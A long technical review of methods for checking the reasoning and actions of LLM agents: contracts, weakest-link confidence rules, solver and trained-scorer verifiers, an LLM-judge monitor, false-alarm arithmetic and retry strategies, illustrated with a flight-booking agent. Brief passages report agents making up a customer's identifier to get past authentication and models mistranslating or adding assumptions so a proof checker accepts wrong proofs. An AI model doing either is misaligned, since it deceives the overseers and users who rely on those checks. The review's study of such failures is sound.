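In the paper's main example, the agent has already moved a file called `report.txt` into a folder called `archive`. The system's scratchpad, its record of the run, contains both names. The user now writes: "Search the moved report for any mention of revenue." The system proceeds as follows:

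1. A small model splits the request into two tasks, entering the folder and searching the file.
2. Another small model works out that the search depends on being in the folder, and code sorts the tasks into that order.
3. Code looks in the scratchpad to see whether the folder exists. It does, so the first task can start.
4. A small model matches the first task to `cd`, the command for changing folders. Code takes the folder's name from the scratchpad.
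5. The same model matches the second task to `grep`, which searches text. Code takes the file's name from the scratchpad and the search word from the user's new message.

The result is two calls:

```
cd(folder='archive')
grep(file_name='report.txt', pattern='revenue')
```

The contract for splitting the request into tasks requires that an available tool can perform each task and that the tasks together cover what the user wants. The scratchpad must start with exactly the settings supplied. Every task must come after the tasks it depends on. A prerequisite can be met, unmet or absent from the scratchpad. If it is absent, the system fetches the information and tests again. If it is unmet, the system skips the task and reports what is blocking it. The chosen function must suit the task, and the system calls it only when every parameter has a value.

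Code can guarantee the order of the tasks and the presence of every parameter, but not that the tasks cover the request, so Bhat and colleagues tested the small model responsible for that. After training, it produced exactly the expected output for 92.8% of unseen synthetic examples. If it returned only the task of entering the folder, the order, the prerequisite and the parameter would all be correct, but the search would never happen. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a small model's output can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, but they have not measured how often this happens.

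Five invariants apply to the whole run:

- The scratchpad never loses an entry.
- Every run ends, either after the last task or with an error if the tasks depend on one another in a circle.
- No function call goes out until every parameter has a value.
- For each value, the system looks in the user's current message before it looks in the scratchpad.
- If a task fails, the system abandons only that task and continues with the next.

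Another of the paper's examples, correcting a passenger's name on a reservation, shows why the order of lookup matters. The new name has to come from the message, because the existing record has the old one. The date of birth has to come from the scratchpad, because the message does not mention it and the correction must not change it.

None of these invariants concerns meaning, and some guarantee less than they seem to. The scratchpad keeps every entry, but a later step may overwrite the value, so an entry that held `report.txt` could end up holding the name of a different file. Continuing after a failed task is safe only if later tasks list all their prerequisites. If the agent failed to enter the archive, and the search did not list being in the right folder as a prerequisite, the search would run in the wrong folder.

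Bhat and colleagues developed several of these rules by working through 300 invented conversations by hand and revising the design whenever a case failed. They required that the scratchpad never lose an entry after it lost information between turns in some cases, and they set the order of lookup after cases in which the system could not find a parameter. A developer can do the same with an agent's own failures, but it takes a lot of work, and the researchers have not tested whether the result transfers to tools the system has never encountered.

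### Forethought without its checks

To measure how much the conditions contributed, Bhat and colleagues ran the same stages without contracts, prerequisite checks or recovery, so each stage passed its output straight to the next. They used two simulated customer-service benchmarks and BFCL v4, which tests function calls over several turns. The scores are percentages.

| Base model | Benchmark | Plain prompting | Stages without checks | Full system |
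|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Airline service | 52.0 | 47.4 | 84.0 |
| | Retail service | 64.9 | 56.0 | 85.1 |
| | BFCL v4 | 61.0 | 14.0 | 64.0 |
| | Average | 59.3 | 39.1 | 77.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline service | 52.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| | Retail service | 75.4 | 69.3 | 92.1 |
| | BFCL v4 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| | Average | 63.1 | 66.4 | 82.4 |

Dividing the work into stages without checks did not reliably help. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average by 20.2 points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3.3. Restoring the contracts and control added 38.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 16.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Bhat and colleagues' explanation is that each added stage is another place to fail, and that without checks an error passes undetected into later stages.

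More than three quarters of GPT-OSS-120B's drop below plain prompting came from BFCL v4, where it scored 14.0. Haiku scored 70.0 there with the same small models and no checks, so errors in the trace probably don't fully explain the low score. GPT-OSS-120B may have been worse than Haiku at handling a faulty trace. Haiku's gain on BFCL v4 came mostly from the stages, and the checks added three points.

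Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the 38.6-point difference is far too large to dismiss as noise. The comparison with plain prompting is also weak because the full system includes five fine-tuned models that the plain version lacks. The version without checks has those models, so comparing it with the full system is fairer. But the researchers removed several components at once, including prerequisite checking, which also fetches missing information, and recovery, which repairs errors. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gain came from detecting errors and how much from fetching information and making repairs.

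*LatticeMind* (2026), which describes an agent that sets up quantum-mechanical simulations of materials, better isolates the effect of each component. Its experiment added one component at a time and ran each version three times on 23 cases. The agent passed 58.0% of runs without a validation gate and 79.7% with a gate that rejected any project failing its checks. Letting the agent repair and resubmit rejected projects raised this to 100%, a gain of about 20 points. The gain from this step was only 10 points on the full benchmark, which is easier.

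### The weakest-link rule

Forethought's invariants restrict what the system does. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, instead restrict how much confidence a conclusion may receive. In their scheme, every claim has a reliability score from 0 to 1, and a function Γ combines the scores of the premises into a score for the conclusion. The function must satisfy five invariants:

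- A single premise keeps its own score, so Γ(*x*) = *x*.
- The order of the premises makes no difference, so Γ(*a*, *b*) = Γ(*b*, *a*).
- Changing a premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it.
- The conclusion never scores higher than its weakest premise, so Γ(*S*) ≤ min(*S*) for any set of scores *S*.
- Raising a premise's score never lowers the conclusion's score.

Under the weakest-link rule, a conclusion can be no stronger than its weakest premise. Gilda and Gilda illustrate this with an argument about the programming language Python. The first two steps are sound and score 0.95 and 0.85. The third, which jumps to the conclusion that all Python programs should use several processes, scores 0.40. Averaging the scores gives 0.73, which hides the bad step, whereas the rule uses the minimum, 0.40.

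Gilda and Gilda use the minimum as their function, but multiplying the scores also satisfies all five invariants. The two can give very different results. For ten steps that each score 0.9:

minimum = 0.9

product = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each score is the probability that a step is right, the product of the scores is the chance of a flawless run, again assuming independent errors. The minimum score is the upper limit on that chance, reached only if the steps always fail together. At the other extreme, if no two errors ever occurred in the same run, every run would contain exactly one error and the chance would be zero.

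The minimum also ignores the length of the chain, so a thousand steps at 0.9 still score 0.9. If a developer accepts any conclusion that scores at least 0.8, a chain of these steps passes at any length under the minimum, but fails from the third step on under the product. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum for steps in series and the product for independent evidence. But for a long chain of uncertain steps, the minimum is likely to be far too high.

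Neither function suits independent pieces of evidence for the same claim. Two separate reviews that each favour a flight should make the agent more confident than either would alone, but the weakest-link rule forbids this. Gilda and Gilda seem to have recognized the problem, because an extended version of their scheme combines quality reviews with a "probabilistic sum", normally *a* + *b* − *ab*. Two reviews at 0.6 then score 0.84, which is higher than either review, although they say the extension preserves the weakest-link rule.

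The larger difficulty is where the scores come from. In the Python example, someone had already recognized that the third step was weak and given it 0.40. The scheme caps the score at 0.35 for an untested conjecture and at 0.75 for a claim that has passed a consistency check, but these caps are defaults that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes.

The paper reports 100 property tests and 16 fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. Each ran on more than 100,000 generated cases. A property test for the weakest-link rule amounts to this:

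```
scores = random_scores()
assert combine(scores) <= min(scores)
```

The test does not involve a language model. It can reveal a mistake in the code that combines the scores, but it would also pass if every score were wrong. Gilda and Gilda also mention a preliminary trial in which their scheme reduced the execution errors OpenAI's GPT-4o made on machine-learning tasks. They give no figures and leave tests on logical reasoning benchmarks to future work.

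### When the environment supplies the condition

In a board game, the rules already define which moves are legal, and the game program rejects illegal ones. In *AutoHarness*, a Google DeepMind study, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) used those rejections to have a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write its own precondition check. In a chess competition, 78% of that model's losses came from illegal moves.

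The model writes a Python function, `is_legal_action`, that takes the board and a proposed move and returns true or false. The researchers run the code in the game and collect up to five failures, which the model uses to rewrite the code. This repeats until every move is legal or time runs out, and took 14.5 rounds on average. During play, the function tests each move the model proposes. If it rejects the move, the model has to try again, with a warning in its prompt.

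In test runs on 145 games, every move was legal. In actual play, a few illegal moves got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games, where the lowest rate of legal moves was 96.6%. The model may have proposed kinds of move that had not come up while it was writing the function. The abstract's claim that the method prevents all illegal moves is therefore slightly too strong.

With the check, the model's average reward in the one-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745, higher than the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a peg-jumping puzzle, where only 68% of its moves had been legal, its reward rose from 0.325 to 0.782. But the check doesn't prevent moves that are legal but bad. In a game about choosing between slot machines, where nearly all moves were legal with or without the check, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208. This drop may be due to chance, since the model played only 20 rounds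 of each game. Such a check is also less necessary for more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 games.

The method depends on an environment that immediately and correctly accepts or rejects every move. An airline's booking system rejects some errors, such as a missing passenger name, but it will accept a valid booking to the wrong city. The measure of success also counts only the illegal moves that get through, so a function that wrongly rejected many legal moves could still score 100%.

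### How conditions go wrong

A condition is too weak if it accepts wrong results. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a condition for a small program. Given a list of numbers, the program must return the position of the last number that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The most common version, 8 of 30 samples, accepted every right answer but also accepted −1 for any list. Only 5 samples were correct, so a vote would have chosen the weak version. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (counting from 0), but a faulty program that never compares the first two numbers would return −1 and pass the check.

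Models often write conditions that are too weak. *PostcondBench* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested models' conditions on 420 functions from real software, each with about two dozen deliberately broken versions. GPT-5's conditions accepted the correct version and caught every broken one for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. On small standalone problems, *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that 39.5% of the contracts written by GPT-5 (Chat) met a similar standard.

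Experts can miss the problem too. Lahiri describes a condition, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfies it. The rule that every flight the agent lists must leave on Friday has the same flaw, because an agent that lists no flights also obeys it.

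Developers can look for such gaps by deliberately adding errors to correct results. For the flight-booking agent, they could take a set of correct bookings, change one detail in each, such as the date, the airport or the number of bags, and count how many altered bookings still pass the checks.

A condition is too strict if it rejects correct results. In the number-list task, a condition that always requires a position would reject −1 even when −1 is the right answer. Bhat and colleagues found a practical case in BFCL v4, where a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to New York and the reference solution uses the codes LAX and JFK from the start. Forethought first looked up the codes and logged in to the booking system, and the benchmark marked this as wrong because the calls did not match the reference. Used as a runtime check, the same comparison would have stopped a correct booking.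 A condition on the resulting booking would allow either sequence of calls.

When human reviewers corrected such cases, Forethought's scores on BFCL v4 rose by 14.5 to 26 points and plain prompting's by 5 to 18.5. Bhat and colleagues do not say that the reviewers were independent of the system's development, so the larger gain for their own system deserves some caution.

Papers use conflicting terms for these two faults. Lahiri calls a condition "sound" if it accepts every correct result and "complete" if it rejects every wrong one, while Dai and colleagues swap the two words.

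A condition can also describe the trace accurately but have little to do with the answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. One problem is about the organs of manatees in a salt marsh. There are 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. If a model adds the number of manatees where it should have added the number of glands per manatee, it reaches the correct total through incorrect reasoning.

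On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these traces passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. A scaffold that rejected every invalid trace would have discarded these correct answers. Some traces also passed every check and still ended in a wrong answer, because the checks did not cover which operation a step used.

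The researchers also trained a model on traces with some of the words shuffled. None of the traces it generated passed the checks, but it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on valid traces. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports a similar result for training on traces unrelated to the problem. Both studies trained models from scratch on narrow tasks, so the connection between trace and answer may be closer in a large reasoning model.

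Some conditions also predict success better than others. In the audits by Leng and colleagues, skipping rules was associated with wrong answers, but failing arithmetic checks on medical formulas was not. Developers can measure this by running an agent on tasks with known answers and comparing its success rates when it meets a condition and when it breaks it. If the two rates are the same, enforcing the condition will stop the same share of good runs as bad ones. This comparison doesn't settle whether to enforce a spending limit, because the traveller wants the agent to respect the limit even when breaking it would lead to a better flight.

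## Choosing what does the checking

Once a developer has settled on a condition, something has to test it. Four kinds of checker are available.

| Checker | What it can judge | How it typically goes wrong | Cost while the model works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Numbers, formats, recorded facts | The developer wrote the wrong condition | Almost nothing |
| Logic solver or proof assistant | Whether one formal statement follows from others | The formal statements differ from the original sentences | Model calls to translate each step, then usually quick solving |
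| Trained scorer | Steps like those it was trained on | It misses errors or puts them in the wrong place, especially on unfamiliar tasks | One run of a fairly small model per step |
| Language model as judge | Anything a developer can describe in words | It accepts plausible arguments and objects to sound ones | One call to a larger model per step |

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows by formal rules.

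### How much code can check

Code gives the same verdict every time, so the main question is how much of a trace it can cover. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, had a model rewrite traces as typed steps. A "compute" step has an expression that code can evaluate. A "deduce" step has premises and a claim, which a language model audits. If the flight-booking agent wrote that two bags at $35 each cost $80, the rewritten step would look something like this, and code would reject it:

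```
compute(bag_fee, "2 * 35", claimed=80)
```

Code handled 81% of the calculation checks on competition mathematics and 62–71% on planning a robot's route, but only 3% on puzzles about family relationships. The language model handled the rest. When the researchers gave the model all the checks, success fell from 82% to 77% on the largest robot tasks but hardly changed on the smallest.

The rewriting can also hide errors, because a model that has read the trace may leave out a constraint that the trace violates. Zhong and colleagues therefore extract the facts and constraints in a separate call given only the question. This raised success from 88.4% to 94.7% on 150 small robot tasks but did not help with the family puzzles. The whole system accepted 9.7% of faulty grade-school mathematics solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones.

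### From a sentence to a solver's verdict

A solver can test inferences that go beyond arithmetic, but only after a model has translated them into logic. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step of the trace is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." VeriCoT checks it as follows:

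1. A model translates the step into the formula age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
2. The solver tests whether the established facts contradict the formula or imply it. They include birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, but nothing yet connects birth years with ages, so they do neither.
3. A model proposes a missing premise from the question, a source document or common sense. Here it is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, or age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*).
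4. The solver tests again. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows, and VeriCoT adds it to the established facts.

To decide whether a step follows, the solver looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the step is false. If no such situation exists, the step passes. Otherwise VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded". It has two other labels, one for steps that contradict the facts and one for steps it can't translate.

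With the premise above, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction if the step had wrongly said "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues write that it would. The premise sets only an upper limit, and an age of 12 would satisfy both the premise and the faulty step. The solver would find the faulty step unproven, but could disprove it only with another premise that sets a lower limit.

A bad premise could even make the faulty step pass. Suppose the model proposed that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth minus three. The solver would approve the step, because this premise contradicts none of the established facts and implies that Charlie is at most 15. Catching the error would require judging the premise itself. VeriCoT can use a second language model to do this, and that model found 84–93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset.

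VeriCoT could verify only a minority of traces:

| Task | Traces that passed | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

In tax law, about five in six correct answers had traces that failed the check. Some of those traces must have had real flaws, but a scaffold that required a pass would have rejected all of those answers. The table counts correct final answers, so it does not show how many faulty steps passed.

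### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such failures in 303 logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated each problem into the language of Lean, a proof assistant, and tried to prove or refute the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in one conclusion as a design that Max adores, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. The answer was wrong, and the language model Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not detect the change of meaning.

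When the researchers locked the translation before asking for the proof, GPT-5 made a different kind of error, adding assumptions of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. Code can catch added assumptions by comparing the assumptions before and after the proof, but it can't catch a mistranslation that was there from the start.

These failures were uncommon when the models wrote the translation and proof together. When they were not told which answer to reach, 94–98% of the conclusions they claimed to have proved or refuted were right, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to force proofs through. Passing the solver's check is therefore good evidence, but it is only as reliable as the translation.

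The translation also accounts for most of the computation. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model translate ordering puzzles for a solver, which then solved them. With one model call per puzzle, the system solved 98.3% of 120 puzzles, while a vote over five ordinary answers solved 70.0%. For a job such as fitting flights into a timetable, letting the solver do the reasoning may be better than having it check a model's attempt. If the model already answers reliably in one call, the translation only adds computation.

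### Models trained to score steps

A trained scorer reads the question and the steps so far, then estimates the probability that the latest step is right. It flags any step that scores below a chosen threshold. The best-known early work is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps in mathematical solutions. Training a scorer on those labels worked better than training it only on whether the final answers were right. Such labels are expensive, but in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on cheaper, automatically guessed labels did very poorly at locating errors.

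The usual test is ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. The checker must identify that step or report that the whole solution is correct. If *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the right step, and *c* is the share of correct solutions that it passes, its score is

F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

This score is low whenever either share is low, so a checker can't score well by flagging everything or passing everything. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results up to November 2026. The two middle columns show *a* and *c* on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and the last column shows the average F1 over four sets.

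| Checker | First error found | Correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, as a judge | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

Math-Shepherd and the Qwen scorer trained on Lightman's labels output only a score. GenPRM and GPRM write an analysis first, which seems to help a lot. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model, did better than all of them without being trained as a scorer. All the judges that Zhang and colleagues list on this test date from 2024, so a current one might have a larger lead. Even GPRM rejected more than a fifth of the correct olympiad solutions.

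GPRM also reads the steps that come after the one it is judging, which a runtime check normally can't do. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the share of errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the scorer stopped penalizing detours that later proved useful. To use GPRM during a run, the scaffold would have to let the model draft the remaining steps before GPRM judges the current one.

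*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that later steps matter because a mistake can look reasonable when the model makes it and become visible only through its consequences. If the flight-booking agent takes "Friday" to mean the wrong week, its next ten steps may all be sensible for that week. An alarm during a run therefore indicates that something has gone wrong by that step, but the cause may be earlier.

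Agents' errors are harder to locate than errors in mathematics. GPRM-14B found the first wrong step in 51% of agent runs on simulated online shopping, and in an average of 54% across three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt found it in 28%.

### A language model as judge

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reasoning Safety Monitor, a judge that runs alongside a reasoning model. The monitor splits the incoming trace into steps at every blank line, or after 512 tokens if there is no blank line. For each new step, the judge receives the question and the whole trace so far. It checks for six kinds of error: misreading the task, invalid inference, miscalculation, repeating itself without progress, drifting from the goal, and concluding without reasoning.

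Suppose the flight-booking agent writes that landing at 14:10 and leaving at 14:45 allows 55 minutes to change planes. The verdict has five fields and might look like this:

```
{"error": true,
 "type": "calculation error",
 "confidence": 0.97,
 "location": "allows 55 minutes to change planes",
 "explanation": "14:10 to 14:45 is 35 minutes."}
```

The first such verdict stops the run. To limit false alarms, the prompt tells the judge to assess only the newest step and to ignore tentative remarks such as "Maybe X is true".

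Wang and colleagues compared the monitor with a trained scorer and with SelfCheck, a method in which a model redoes each step and compares the results. They used 600 faulty traces and two collections of correct ones.

| | Monitor | Trained scorer (Qwen2.5-PRM) | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error located | 92.0% | 74.3% | 33.1% |
| False alarms, correct ProcessBench traces | 2.1% | 3.6% | 59.1% |
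| False alarms, correct BIG-Bench Mistake traces | 5.8% | 41.1% | 53.5% |

The 92.0% probably overstates how well the monitor would do on ordinary errors. Two thirds of the faulty traces came from deliberate attacks, which tend to cause conspicuous failures such as endless repetition. In the traces that went wrong naturally, most errors were invalid inferences or miscalculations. The monitor located 95% of miscalculations but only 77% of invalid inferences. The false-alarm rates are shares of whole traces, so they can't be compared directly with per-step rates.

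Removing the list of error types from the judge's prompt made some models much worse at locating the first error. The share of first errors located fell from 92.0% to 59.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 89.7% to 73.0% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, fell only from 90.3% to 88.8%, so a developer doesn't necessarily need a commercial model for this job.

The monitor adds little delay because it works in parallel, but the judge has to read a lot of text. For a trace of 50 steps with 100 tokens each, it reads

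100 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 127,500 tokens

although the trace has only 5,000. Reusing stored computation for the earlier text can cut this cost. The monitor also needs the raw trace, which some commercial services replace with a summary.

### Testing a trace by changing its inputs

Some wrong traces contain no step that looks wrong. In Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, attempted the GSM8K word problems, and 67% of its wrong traces contained no false equation. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model wrote:

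16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82

The arithmetic is right, but there is no reason to multiply the eggs by the number eaten. Hegde's method turns the trace into a small program by replacing its numbers with the quantities in the question:

```
def trace(eggs, eaten, baked, price):
    return price * (eggs * eaten - eaten - baked)
```

It then changes one quantity and runs the program. With a price of $5, the program returns 205. When Hegde gave the model the changed question, the model output 450. The mismatch suggests that the trace does not describe a procedure the model follows consistently. The method does not require the right answer or a judge.

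A match was much better evidence than a mismatch. Of the 847 traces that Hegde could test, 31.6% had the right answer, compared with 60.6% of those whose prediction matched. Predictions failed to match for 83.6% of the traces with wrong answers, but also for 45.5% of those with right answers. Good traces often failed mainly because the model got the changed question wrong, as it did for all but 28.6% of them. A stronger model should cause fewer of these false alarms, though Hegde has not tested one.

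This kind of test would suit the flight-booking agent's sums. The scaffold could double the baggage fee and check whether the agent's new total matches what the old trace's arithmetic gives with the new fee. The test would not suit a judgement about early mornings. Even among the word problems, 29% had no number that Hegde's method could safely change.

### How many alarms are real

A checker's error rates have to be combined with the share of steps that are wrong in the first place. Suppose 2% of steps are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps. For 1,000 steps, this gives:

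| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong steps | 16 | 4 |
| 980 correct steps | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, about a quarter. In general, if *b* is the share of wrong steps, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

False alarms also add up over a long trace. If they are independent, a correct trace of 50 steps escapes them all with probability

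0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

so a scaffold that halts at every alarm would stop 92% of correct traces. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain traces, such as those written in an unusual style, and more than 8% would then escape. But the problem remains serious. To let 90% of correct 50-step traces through, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step. The Reasoning Safety Monitor may come close to this on ProcessBench. If the correct traces there average ten steps, which is only a guess, its 2.1% per trace also works out at about 0.2% per step.

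A less accurate checker can still be useful if it runs less often. If the flight-booking agent's judge runs only once, just before payment, a 5% false-alarm rate stops 5% of good bookings. Checks are also more useful at steps where mistakes are common. At a type of step that is wrong 20% of the time, 80% of the same checker's alarms flag actual mistakes.

How many alarms need to be real depends on what the scaffold does with them. Hegde had the model retry the questions that a detector had flagged, and used the new answer each time. The retry corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 74.6% of the right ones. By the same break-even rule as for critiques, retrying pays only if the share of real alarms is above

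0.746 / (0.123 + 0.746) ≈ 86%

Hegde's detector, which examined the trace's text and equations, reached 87.6%. The retries gained eight correct answers in 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance. A checker that was right in only a quarter of its alarms would have done harm here, but it might be good enough to decide which steps should get a check that uses more resources.

### Blind spots that the checker shares

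Sending every flagged step to a second checker can filter out false alarms. If the second checker has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, it confirms about 13 of the 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so 84% of the remaining alarms are real. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 65 alarms, including the false ones.

The same problem affects the errors that a checker misses. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 errors, of which 60 are obvious and 40 subtle, and a checker catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. Its measured detection rate is 80%. If it then checks a reasoning model that corrects its own obvious errors, only subtle errors remain, and the checker's detection rate falls to 50%. The more the checker's abilities resemble the generator's, the more its measured detection rate overstates what it adds.

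There is some direct evidence that a model can repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work. Wang and colleagues attribute SelfCheck's poor results to the model repeating its original mistake when it redoes a step. In Hegde's experiment, 95 of the 579 wrong traces passed because the model's answer to the changed question matched the faulty program. Abbasloo and Cheng found that models that critique their own answers can also change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

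A check can still help when the same model wrote the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues used one Qwen model to write traces, translate them and audit them, and its success rate on the robot tasks rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. Most of that gain remained when model audits replaced the code checks. On competition mathematics, the same replacement removed the whole gain, though that gain was only two problems out of 30. Asking a model whether one claim follows from a few stated premises may avoid some of the mistakes it makes when working through an entire problem.

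Benchmarks whose errors are harder to spot give a more realistic estimate of how well a checker will work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' answers to recent olympiad problems, because a checker in use will have to find the subtle mistakes that strong models make. Developers can also test a checker on mistakes their own agent made and did not correct, and they can give the checker information the agent did not have when it made its choice. A second model that reads only the flight-booking agent's trace may accept the wrong Portland for the same reason the agent did, but code that compares the ticket's airport with the one the traveller confirmed will catch the mistake.

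## Responding when a check fails

A scaffold can respond to a failed check in six main ways, and most scaffolds combine several of them.

| Response | When it suits | Example for the flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The agent could not undo it | Code refuses a payment above the limit |
| Give feedback and continue | The model can correct the mistake from where it is | The agent learns that the fare excludes a bag, and adds one |
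| Go back to the last good step | Later steps already depend on the mistake | The agent returns to the point where it misread "Friday" |
| Try another branch | Several routes look plausible and a checker can compare them | The agent works out three itineraries and keeps the best |
| Hand over to a person | Only a person knows the answer or may authorize the action | The traveller decides whether a 50-minute connection is acceptable |
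| Abstain | The condition still fails after several attempts | The agent books nothing and explains why |

### Blocking an action

Code that refuses a forbidden action reliably prevents it, but the agent still has to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. The checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking any rule. The agents often got past the authentication step by making up a customer's identifier. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same gap across the field between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

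Blocking a forbidden action can also raise the success rate if the action would have ruined the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports such a case, using a few small Python tests of tool arguments and database records. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into blocks of this kind, reports the same effect on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that cancels an ineligible booking there corrupts the database and fails the task, but if code refuses the cancellation, the agent can still find another plan. The block mainly made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts, divided by its single-attempt success rate, rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

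On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, the same method lowered the success rate on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points. Some of these tasks have exactly the same form as the attacks, so a rule that blocks the attacks also blocks the tasks.

### Trying again

An agent can retry with or without information about what went wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several versions of retrying on 55 failed runs. Ordinary code had caught the failures by recomputing the agent's stated total or detecting a skipped tool call that was required. The scaffold returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there.

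| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, with the values involved | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Only the version that named the failed check was still statistically significantly better than a plain retry after a correction for testing five versions. It raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the retries could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Giving the values didn't seem to help further, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Retrying doesn't help when the tool itself is broken, because the agent will only get the same faulty result again. Dubey ends those runs early and passes the problem on.

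*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a simple way to organize retries. When a step fails, the scaffold stays at that step and adds the checker's message to the prompt for the next attempt. When the step passes, the scaffold removes the messages about failed attempts before moving on. If the step reaches a fixed number of retries, the scaffold reports failure. On three coding tasks, this method raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points for small models that could follow instructions, and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation.

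Repeating an action is riskier than rewriting text. If an agent's booking request times out, the airline may have issued the ticket anyway, and a second request would buy another. *RetryBench* (2026) considers a retry justified when there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later, or when the provider guarantees that repeating the request with the same identifying key will not create a second booking. A search that finds no ticket is weak evidence that the first attempt failed, since the booking may still be processing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents were more reliable when they checked the outside system before retrying. It suggests that future versions could also wait and check again, ask a person, or stop.

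### Retrying until the checker accepts

If the checker makes mistakes, a scaffold that retries until something passes will eventually accept some wrong answers. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *T* the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and *F* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

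This formula does not include the number of retries. More retries produce answers to more questions, but they do not make the accepted answers more reliable.

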